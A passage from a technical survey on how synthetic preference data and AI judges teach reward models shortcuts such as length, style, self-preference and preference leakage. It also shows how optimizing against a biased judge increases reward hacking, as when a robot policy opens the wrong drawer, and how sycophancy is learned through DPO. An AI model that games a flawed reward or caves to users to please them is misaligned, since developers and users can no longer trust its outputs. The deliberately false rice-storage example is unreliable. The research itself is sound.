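A model told to write a version with a factual error might produce:

> Cooked rice always keeps for three weeks in the refrigerator, so there is absolutely no need to worry! Simply leave it in the pot.

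A judge could pick out the loser without knowing anything about rice, because the bad reply has:

- 24 words instead of 33, and two sentences instead of three
- the absolute words "always" and "absolutely"
- a single number where the good reply gives a range
- no sentence beginning with "if"
- an exclamation mark
- the reassurance "no need to worry"
- the filler word "simply"
- an opening copied from the good reply, with words added

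If a different model writes the flawed version, the judge can also identify it by that model's usual vocabulary and formatting. Creating the flawed version by changing only "days" to "weeks" in the good reply would remove all these clues. But if the method always exaggerates quantities, the judge could still learn to reject whichever reply has the larger number.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of reward models trained to prefer harmful advice, Puri and Prakash (2026) warn against generating both replies in a preference pair in a single call. The generating model may write them to contrast with each other and add stylistic cues that a reward model could use instead of the content. To avoid this, they generated the harmful replies first and the sound ones in a separate pass, and matched the two for length and hedging. They did this as a precaution and didn't measure how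 much contrast a single call would have added.

The choice of generator also affects how easily judges detect a flaw. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took 200 test questions with flawed answers by GPT-4o and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers from the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle, yet every judge did worse on Claude's, by 17.8 percentage points on average and by up to 40 on factual errors. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to find, or GPT-4o's may have been easier to recognize by their style. The ranking of the judges changed little, so a developer could still use either set to choose a judge.

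### A reply to an altered prompt

Wang and colleagues wanted losing replies that were well written. Their recipe has four steps:

1. A language model answers the real prompt, and this reply is the winner.
2. The model sees the prompt and the winner, and writes a related prompt with a different meaning.
3. In the same call, it writes a good answer to the altered prompt.
4. The developer pairs this answer with the *original* prompt and marks it as the loser.

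For the rice question, the altered prompt might ask how long uncooked rice keeps in a cupboard. Both answers could be accurate and fluent, so the judge has to check which one addresses the question. It could still take a shortcut by counting the words shared by the prompt and the reply, since "uncooked" and "cupboard" appear only in the loser. The model also has the winner in its context when it writes the loser, so the contrast that Puri and Prakash warn about could arise here too.

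The judge in training then wrote 15 evaluations of each pair. Wang and colleagues kept one whose verdict matched the planned winner, and dropped the pair if none did. This filter removes few wrong labels. Suppose the planned loser is better and the judge picks the planned winner only 10% of the time. If the evaluations are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%, so the pair usually stays in the training data with the wrong label and an evaluation that argues for it.

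Later judges that write out their reasoning still learn from synthetic pairs. *J1* (2025) uses them for tasks with and without checkable answers, and trains the judge with reinforcement learning that rewards correct and consistent verdicts.

### Several replies ranked by an existing judge

In the fourth recipe, a policy writes several replies, none of them intended as the winner. An existing judge ranks them, and a new judge trains on the result. *West-of-N* (2024) introduced a version in which the best and worst of N replies form the pair. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia had several models answer each prompt. A language model ranked the replies at first, but Nvidia later switched to a reward model, citing the importance of accuracy on hard comparisons. The GPT-labeled half of the Olmo 3 data is a more recent example.

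When preference pairs consist of the replies an old judge scored highest and lowest, a new judge trained on them can learn the old judge's biases. If the old judge scores longer replies higher, the top reply out of many will tend to be long and the bottom one short, so the selected pair shows the bias more strongly than a random pair would.

### How much the generators give away

When one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, any habit that differs between them helps predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how much. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's replies that have some feature, and p_r the share for the rejected model. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it can't separate the replies, picks the labeled winner with probability

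1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), only the chosen reply has headings, and the rule is right. In 42%, both replies or neither have them, and guessing is right half the time. The rule's accuracy is therefore 49% + 21% = 70%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because this accuracy stays the same.

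An average over all prompts can also hide a trace. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of math replies and 20% of programming replies, and the smaller one does the opposite, each uses them half the time overall. The formula then gives 50% for the whole dataset but 80% within each subject. A judge that can tell math from programming can use both patterns.

Curci and colleagues measured length in real pairs.

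| Source of the chosen reply | Source of the rejected reply | Chosen reply is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | Same pool | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |

For the OLMo pair, length barely helps to tell chosen replies from rejected ones, but formatting does help. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash marks ranked a randomly selected chosen reply above a randomly selected rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of generators, it did so 100% of the time.

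These traces may explain why data from single pairs of generators trained policies poorly in the same study. Judge-ranked data from many models raised a small OLMo model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. Across the policies tested, single-pair training made chosen and rejected replies easier to separate, by about 27 percentage points, without a matching gain on benchmarks.

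When Curci and colleagues drew replies from nine models, still without a judge, three of four policies improved more than they had with single pairs. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The gains remained well below those from judge-ranked data. The researchers didn't remove the traces, so the evidence that the traces caused the harm is indirect.

Geng and colleagues had reported that single-pair data worked as well as judge-ranked data. The studies used different policies, prompts and generators, which could explain the conflicting results. Even in the earlier study, pairing a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse. Both studies trained policies with DPO, so neither shows what a separate judge would learn from the pairs.

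### Traits that do not show in any single pair

Some traces are harder to find than headings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

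Much of the increase came from the pairs labeled by model size. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen replies, gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the labels were swapped, so that the small model's replies were always the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Because the prompts and replies were the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that the labeling rule mattered.

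The replies looked harmless. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations in the full dataset, and the model never gave in. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply won only 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged as suspicious by a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior didn't reduce the effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. They trained policies directly on the pairs, so a reward model might not pick up the same trait.

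### Preference Leakage

A model that writes training data for a policy may later grade that policy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this inflates the grades. They call the trained policy a student, and distinguish three ways in which the data generator and the judge can be related:

- **Same model:** one model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance:** one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, or learned from its output.
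- **Same family:** the two share a design and much of their training data, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They started from versions without chat training to keep out habits learned from other models. The trained copies answered 1,305 questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared answers from copies that had imitated different models and judged which was better.

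The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. In one comparison, GPT-4o preferred its student's answers 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred those answers 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini preferred its own student's answers 63.2% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred them 44.9% of the time, so Gemini's rate is 16.9% above the average. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in quality that both recognized would not raise the score.

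The table gives the average over the two tests.

| The two generators, also the judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row shows that leakage isn't universal. GPT-4o and Llama may judge responses similarly, in which case neither would favor its own student over the other's.

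Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inheritance test used a student of each judge to generate the training data for a new student. The bias was nearly as large as before, even though the new student was not trained on text from the judge. The family tests used other GPT and Gemini models as judges, and the older ones showed little bias.

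The training method also affected the score. All these students learned by imitating whole answers. When the generators only chose between two replies, and the students learned from those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. Developers use synthetic preference labels in a way closer to this second setup, so 23.6% would be a poor estimate of the effect of such labels.

Developers can avoid ordinary self-preference by not letting a model grade its own answers. Preference leakage is harder to detect because the judge grades a different model, and developers often don't disclose what that model learned from. When judges were asked whether a single answer came from their student, they were right 41–53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a small text classifier sorted the answers by student with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contain detectable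 traces, and the judges seem to respond to them without recognizing the source.

Some of these traces are stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had a similar effect. For Llama and Gemini, removing style lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The score also rose with the share of training data from the related generator, without a threshold, so mixing in other data doesn't give a clear safe level.

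Evidence from public rankings is weaker. Three Vicuna models trained on ChatGPT conversations ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, which uses human votes. The shift is small, the three models are related, and the two rankings differ in more than their judges.

### Later tests of self-preference

Newer studies disagree about how strongly judges favor their own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four influential experiments, adding a control for each judge's uncertainty. An unsure judge makes mistakes both for and against its own writing, and earlier studies could count the mistakes in its favor as bias. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though some bias remained.

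*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for answers from a judge's own family in any of three model families. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge showed some self-preference on medical answers. The size of this preference varied with the judge and the measure, which may explain part of the disagreement.

These studies tested judges on answers from themselves or their model family, not from students, so they are only indirect evidence about preference leakage. The objection about uncertainty is also weaker against the leakage score, because two judges that guessed at random would each choose each student half the time, and the score would be zero. But the generators in the main experiment all date from 2024, and their scores may not carry over to current models.

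### Where synthetic pairs match human labels

Despite these traces, synthetic pairs can produce good judges. Wang and colleagues raised Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench from 75.4 to 88.3 by training it on pairs made with altered prompts. The same model scored 85.6 when trained in a similar way on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. A different kind of reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8, so the synthetic pairs didn't beat every model trained on human labels. Agreement with human ratings rose less than the RewardBench score, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs.

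The early reward model from Kim and colleagues, trained on 13,687 synthetic pairs, did as well as one trained on 11,738 human-labeled pairs. Training on the full human dataset of 43,835 pairs gave 71.8% accuracy, up from 65.2%.

Labeling by model size also saves money. Geng and colleagues compared their data with the preference data for the open model Tülu 3, which cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o. Their size-based labels cost nothing, and training on them gave an average benchmark score of 63.4, against 63.0 for the Tülu 3 data. When they had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on those labels gave 62.9.

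Writing the replies still takes computing power. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, instead create new pairs by adding small random changes to the numerical representations of 1,000 human-labeled pairs. Their method generates pairs 18 times as fast as one that writes text, and the resulting reward models did better at choosing among 16 replies.

Synthetic pairs also let researchers decide what differs between the replies. Puri and Prakash trained one reward model on 1,000 medical or financial pairs in which the harmful reply was always labeled as better. It scored the harmful reply higher in 86–97% of pairs from subjects outside its training data. A control model, trained on medical pairs that differed in politeness but gave sound advice in both replies, did so in only 9.5% of test pairs. A different language model had written the test pairs, so the first reward model must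 have learned more than patterns specific to the model that wrote its training pairs.

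## How a judge comes to rely on a shortcut

A judge trained on flawed labels doesn't have to learn the flaw, because it can rely instead on real signs of quality, such as correct arithmetic, that also predict the labels. How much weight it gives to a shortcut depends on how the shortcut and quality are related in the training pairs. For a simple kind of judge, a short calculation gives this weight.

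### Core features and shortcut features

The calculation comes from *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes each response by a list of numbers, called features, and separates those that determine how good the response is from those that merely accompany quality in the training data. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), calls the first kind core features and the second kind spurious features, which is another name for shortcuts.

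Take a judge that sees one core feature, accuracy, and one shortcut, length. For a preference pair, only the differences between the chosen and rejected responses matter, and the judge adds them up with a weight for each:

score gap = w_a × (difference in accuracy) + w_l × (difference in length).

Moya and colleagues state their theory for DPO, which fits a reward model implicitly. In the simple policies they analyze, the gap between two implicit scores is also a weighted sum of feature differences. DPO fits the weights with the same logistic loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model, except that a constant, β, multiplies the gap and the reference model sets the starting point. With β = 1 and a starting point of zero, the two losses are identical, so the results also apply to reward models.

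During training, each pair pushes the weights toward whatever its chosen response has more of. The push fades as the score gap grows, and for small gaps its strength is about 1/2 − gap/4. Training settles where the average push is zero, which gives

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ.

Here μ contains the average difference in each feature, and Σ contains the average products of those differences, including each difference multiplied by itself.

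For a worked example, scale both features so that their average squared difference is 1. Suppose the chosen response is ahead by 0.5 in accuracy and 0.4 in length on average. The average product of the two differences is 0.5, so responses with a big lead in accuracy tend to have a big lead in length too. The formula then amounts to two equations:

w_a + 0.5 w_l = 2 × 0.5

0.5 w_a + w_l = 2 × 0.4

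The solution is w_a = 0.8 and w_l = 0.4. If two responses are equally accurate and one is longer by one unit, this judge gives the longer one a 60% chance of being preferred. A response that is one unit shorter has to be half a unit more accurate to get the same score.

### The mean and leakage

The weight on length has two sources. The first is that chosen responses are longer on average, so length predicts the winner directly. The second is leakage from the correlation between length and accuracy. In this example, the first source contributes 2.67 times the average length difference, and leakage contributes −0.67 regardless of that difference.

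| Average length difference | Part from the mean | Part from leakage | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +1.07 | −0.67 | +0.40 |
| 0.25 | +0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The last row shows a surprising result of trying to remove a length bias. A developer might choose training pairs so that the winners and losers are equally long on average. If accuracy and length remain correlated across pairs, the judge still uses length, but now penalizes longer responses.

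The judge learns to penalize length because the loss is lowest when every winner has a moderate lead. Winners that are far more accurate also tend to be longer, so subtracting points for length makes the leads more even. The weight on accuracy can then rise to 1.33, compared with 1 for a judge that doesn't take length as an input. When two responses are equally accurate, the judge that penalizes length gives the longer one only a 34% chance of winning.

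Some newer reward models behave similarly. They rejected correct math solutions more often when the solutions were padded. Balanced training data could cause this, but nobody has shown that it did in those models. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a training method that cancels the average style difference between chosen and rejected responses, has the same weakness. Its developers acknowledge that leakage remains when style and factual content are correlated, and they rely on keeping the score gaps small.

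In the middle row, the two parts cancel and the judge gives length no weight. Moya and colleagues treat such exact cancellation as a rare exception, and mathematically it is, because almost any change to the averages destroys it. But it also arises naturally when a labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model and gives weight only to accuracy, with a weight of 1. The labeler's winners will still be somewhat longer, because accurate responses tend to be longer, and under the same approximation their average lead in length is exactly 0.25. The judge then recovers the labeler's weights, including the zero for length. If the labeler also gives credit for length, the average lead rises above 0.25 and the judge learns to favor longer responses. If a developer trims the average lead to zero, the judge learns to favor shorter ones.

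*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' blog post about the work, says that reliance on shortcuts arises even when the labels perfectly match quality. This doesn't have to happen if the judge can measure quality as well as the labeler did, but often the judge can't. For example, a judge that can't check a proof but can see its length will use length as a stand-in, even if every label is right.

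The weights in the table are approximate because score gaps in the example are typically around 1, which is near the limit of the small-gap formula's accuracy. A fully trained judge would have somewhat different weights.

### Why more data doesn't remove the reliance

Both μ and Σ are averages over the source of the training pairs. Adding more pairs from the same source makes the estimates of these averages more precise but doesn't change the averages themselves, so the judge learns the same weights with less random variation. Moya and colleagues split a judge's shortfall on new data into a part due to limited training data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to the difference between the training data and the new data, which doesn't.

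The second part does harm only if the relationship between the shortcut and quality changes. As long as longer responses are better about as often as they were in training, a judge can rely partly on word count without harm. If length stops tracking quality, the weight on length adds noise to the scores. If the relationship reverses, the judge favors worse responses.

Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network as a reward model on simulated data. They scrambled the core and shortcut features together so that the network couldn't read either one directly. When they reversed the relationship between shortcuts and quality in the test pairs, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, half the rate of random guessing. Accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The core features contained a lot of random noise and one of the shortcuts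 contained very little, so that shortcut was the easier guide to quality. The experiment is therefore a good model of a judge that can't measure quality well, but a poor basis for estimating how strongly judges rely on shortcuts in general.

They also used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as building age, lobby size and the number of employees had no effect on which was better, but had a 0.99 correlation with the better choice in the training data.

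| Relationship in the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% |
| Removed | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

Here the labels trained a policy directly, without a separate judge. The model still did better than chance when the relationship was reversed, so it had learned something about what makes a hotel good. Few real shortcuts are as reliable as these, so the drop for a real judge could be much smaller.

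Since the averages are the problem, developers have to change which pairs they train the judge on. For instance, they can add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in shortcut features.

### Shortcuts learned from human labels

Unlike the simple judge above, large reward models can also memorize individual pairs. A model that favors long replies can therefore still judge a training pair correctly when the short reply won, so the preference will not show in its accuracy on the training data.

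Verhoeven and colleagues separated memorized answers from general rules in two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who chatted with 21 language models. Community has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and the replies in each comparison all came from the same model.

They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times, each time on a different random subset of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They held out whole users at a time, so a model tested on someone's choice had not learned from that person's other choices. They then calculated, for each pair,

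counterfactual memorization = (average probability of the human choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not).

If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, memorization is only 0.05, because the models could predict this choice from what they had learned elsewhere. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.35, memorization is 0.60, and the general rules the models learned favor the wrong reply. A low score can also mean that the models did badly either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues examined both averages as well as the difference.

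To find out which kinds of pairs the models memorized, researchers used language models to annotate each reply with 84 features, including its complexity, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They added information about the users and conversations, then trained a small network to predict memorization from the differences between the two replies. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community.

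In PRISM, the most important predictor was which language model had written each reply. Reward models don't receive this information, but they can infer it from the reply's style. The reward models strongly favored some language models over others, broadly in line with the users' own preferences. When a reply from a usually popular model lost, they were fairly accurate on pairs they had trained on and much less accurate on other pairs. They had apparently learned whose replies tend to win and memorized the exceptions. The human labels thus contain a weaker version of the shortcut in the synthetic pairs described earlier, where one model writes every winner and there are no exceptions to memorize.

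All the replies in a Community comparison came from the same model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut there. Instead, they had trouble predicting unseen choices by people who had at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's makers had organized to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized a trait of how the data was collected. But these people may instead have wanted different things from a chatbot, in which case the models failed to learn a real difference in preferences.

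As one would expect from the mean preference, the reward models favored the longer or more complex reply on unseen pairs, including in cases where people preferred the simpler one. They got many of those cases right only after training on them. In some of the PRISM pairs with the highest memorization, the preferred reply was a single word. The models also generally predicted that a reply complying with the request would beat a refusal, and they had to memorize the cases in which people preferred the refusal.

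The models also memorized pairs they shouldn't have needed to memorize. When users rated one reply far above the other, training on the pair made the models much more confident about it, but hardly more confident about equally clear-cut pairs they hadn't seen. The Bradley–Terry loss may contribute to this, because it keeps falling as the score gap widens, even after the model has the order right. Verhoeven and colleagues would rather models memorized close or controversial comparisons, where general rules are less useful. For PRISM, the training objective also used the users' ratings, which might have widened the gaps on clear-cut pairs, but the pattern was similar for Community, where the objective didn't use ratings.

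With only five held-out models per pair, the score for any single pair is noisy. The analysis also finds only associations, so a feature that predicts memorization may not cause it. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The study tested only judges, so it doesn't show what a policy trained against them would do.

### Strong judges trained by weak labelers

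Developers might hope that a capable judge will recognize good answers despite errors in its training labels, because a large language model already knows a great deal before it is trained as a judge.

Weak-to-strong training tests this hope. Researchers train a small model on trusted labels, use it to label new examples, and then train a larger model on the small model's labels alone. If the larger model is more accurate than the small one, it has corrected some of the errors in its training data.

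The loss does not encourage this directly. Say the weak labeler gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and A is actually worse. If p is the strong judge's probability for A, its loss on this pair is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A strong judge that fits its labels perfectly therefore repeats every mistake. It can only improve on the labeler by fitting the labels imperfectly, and the result depends on which parts of them it fails to fit.

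In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs, a strong judge could correct the random flips, because reproducing them would require memorizing each one. But it would copy the flips that depended on reply length, because that pattern is no harder to learn than a rule such as "the accurate reply wins". A more capable judge may still do this, because it is also better at detecting subtle patterns in a labeler's mistakes.

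Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tried weak-to-strong training on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to label data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to label data for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the datasets' original labels. They tested each judge on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two in the same category. The table shows the Llama judges' accuracy for two of the helpfulness datasets.

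| Trained on | Tested on | Weak labeler | Strong judge, weak labels | Strong judge, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
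| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

The strong judges did correct some errors. Across both model families, they beat their labelers in 9 of 12 tests on the dataset they had trained on, with an average gain of 1.2 percentage points. On other datasets, they beat them in 22 of 24 tests, with an average gain of 2.4 points.

Strong judges trained on weak labels are often inaccurate on unfamiliar data, a fragility Le and colleagues emphasize, but the weak labels explain little of it. On a new dataset, these judges were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong judge trained on that dataset's own labels. Judges trained on another dataset's original labels were already 5.22 points less accurate, so the weak labels added only 1.15 points to the gap. Their effect can be much larger in individual cases. With HelpSteer3 as the source, weak labels lowered the Llama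 judge's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 6.6 points, while the judge trained on weak Anthropic Helpful labels lost almost nothing.

The researchers suspect that training on weak labels overwrites useful things the strong model had learned earlier. They tested this by penalizing changes to the model's internal representations of the replies. The penalty reduced the average performance drop caused by weak labels on new datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23. Another method, which encourages the strong judge to make confident predictions even where they differ from the labeler's, only reduced the drop to 1.05. The penalty's success fits the idea that a strong model corrects errors by drawing on earlier knowledge. However, the penalty helped less in some combinations of datasets than in others, and the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

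These gains don't show that a strong judge stops relying on a shortcut. The preferred reply is the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, and in 34–43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets. A judge that copied its labeler's preference for long replies would therefore benefit on every helpfulness dataset, and one that copied a preference for short replies would benefit on every harmlessness dataset. Detecting either preference would require pairs in which it favors the worse reply.

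Strong models can also add their own errors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, counted the cases in which a strong model was confidently wrong about a pair of replies on which the weak model was close to 50–50. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure involves only the two models' confidence. Across four training procedures and two datasets, these errors were most closely associated with how widely the strong model's scores varied, and less closely with how much the two models' scores moved together. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that trained policies gave to the replies, so the result is only indirect evidence about separate judges.

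The form of the labels may contribute to these errors. In this study, the weak model's labels recorded only which reply it preferred, so a 51–49 decision looked the same in the training data as a 99–1 decision. Le and colleagues instead trained the strong judge on the weak model's probabilities, which also record how close each decision was.

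## How optimization carries a judge's bias into the policy

A judge that has learned a shortcut gives high scores to some bad responses. When developers train a policy to score well with this judge, those responses can become more common, even if the judge scores good responses higher still. A short formula shows when this happens.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Under the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy for a given prompt maximizes

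average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no further gain. For that to hold, the quantity

score − β × log(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives

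new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z,

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot's task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeds in 17.2% of attempts, opens a different drawer in 14.1%, and fails in another way in 68.7%. The table uses invented scores and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/β) | Old share × exp(score/β) | New share |
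|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 41% |

This judge ranks every success above every failure, yet the robot now opens the wrong drawer nearly twice as often. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, replacing other failures, which the judge scores much lower.

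### Which outcomes become more common

The formula also gives the speed of the change. As the penalty weakens, 1/β increases, and

rate of change of log(share) = outcome's average score − policy's average score.

An outcome therefore becomes more likely as long as it scores above the policy's current average. In the example, the average starts at 0.38, so an outcome that scores 0.75 becomes more likely at first. The average rises during training, so an outcome that starts above it can later fall below it.

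The next table continues the example with weaker penalties. The last two columns show what happens if the judge slightly prefers the wrong drawer.

| β | Success (wrong drawer scores 0.75) | Wrong drawer | Success (wrong drawer scores 0.85) | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

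With the first judge, wrong-drawer failures peak at about 35% and then decline. With the second, success more than doubles before it collapses. A developer who stopped at β = 0.1 would see success rise from 17% to 42%, but couldn't tell whether the rise had a good explanation or a bad one without also counting wrong-drawer failures.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect but depends only on how the responses are ranked. With N = 8, a response at the very top of the policy's score range becomes about eight times as common, while one in the middle becomes about 16 times rarer.

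A judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a fallible checker that marks each answer right or wrong. In its model, which has one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, training improves the policy whenever the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Otherwise the policy stagnates or gets worse. The size of the gap between these two probabilities affects only how fast the policy changes.

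That result is reassuring about random errors but doesn't cover errors concentrated in one kind of failure. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the checker accepts 80% of them. Another 10% of all answers contain a persuasive mistake, and the checker accepts 90% of those but only 5% of the remaining wrong answers. It then accepts only 22% of wrong answers overall. But it accepts both right answers and persuasive mistakes more often than the 51% average, so optimization makes both more common, and the persuasive mistakes at first grow proportionally faster.

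### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in trained robot policies. The shares in the drawer example come from the paper's starting policy.

The researchers simulated a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open and instructed a robot to open the middle one. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. They measured this from the simulator's record of object positions, which the judges didn't see.

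Robometer used eight video frames to estimate the probability that an attempt had succeeded, and that estimate was the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers tested every policy on the same 512 episodes before and after training. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and true completion and three runs for each of the others.

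| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. The change under true completion was small enough to be due to chance. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so the difference between these rows is good evidence that the reward caused the extra failures. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

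In a second study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 episodes going one way and 50 the other. As in the worked example, the policy mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that looked like progress, including both successes and wrong-object failures.

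### Why two common checks missed it

Before using a judge as a reward, developers often check whether it separates successes from failures. A standard measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was .850, but it was .539, barely better than chance, when wrong-object failures were the only failures counted.

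The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, for which the AUROC was .914:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

The easy failures outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one, so the judge looks accurate.

The other common check is whether task success rises during training. It did, so this check passed too.

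Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored old videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores dropped to almost zero. When they changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .747, while attempts that had opened the top drawer, which were wrong-object failures under the original instruction, averaged .602.

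In the second study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end. Success also rose throughout, so stopping early would have limited these failures only by giving up some of the gain in success.

### Trials on a physical robot

The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm and cabinet without further training. They tested each condition 120 times, and every condition except the starting policy covered three training runs.

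| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
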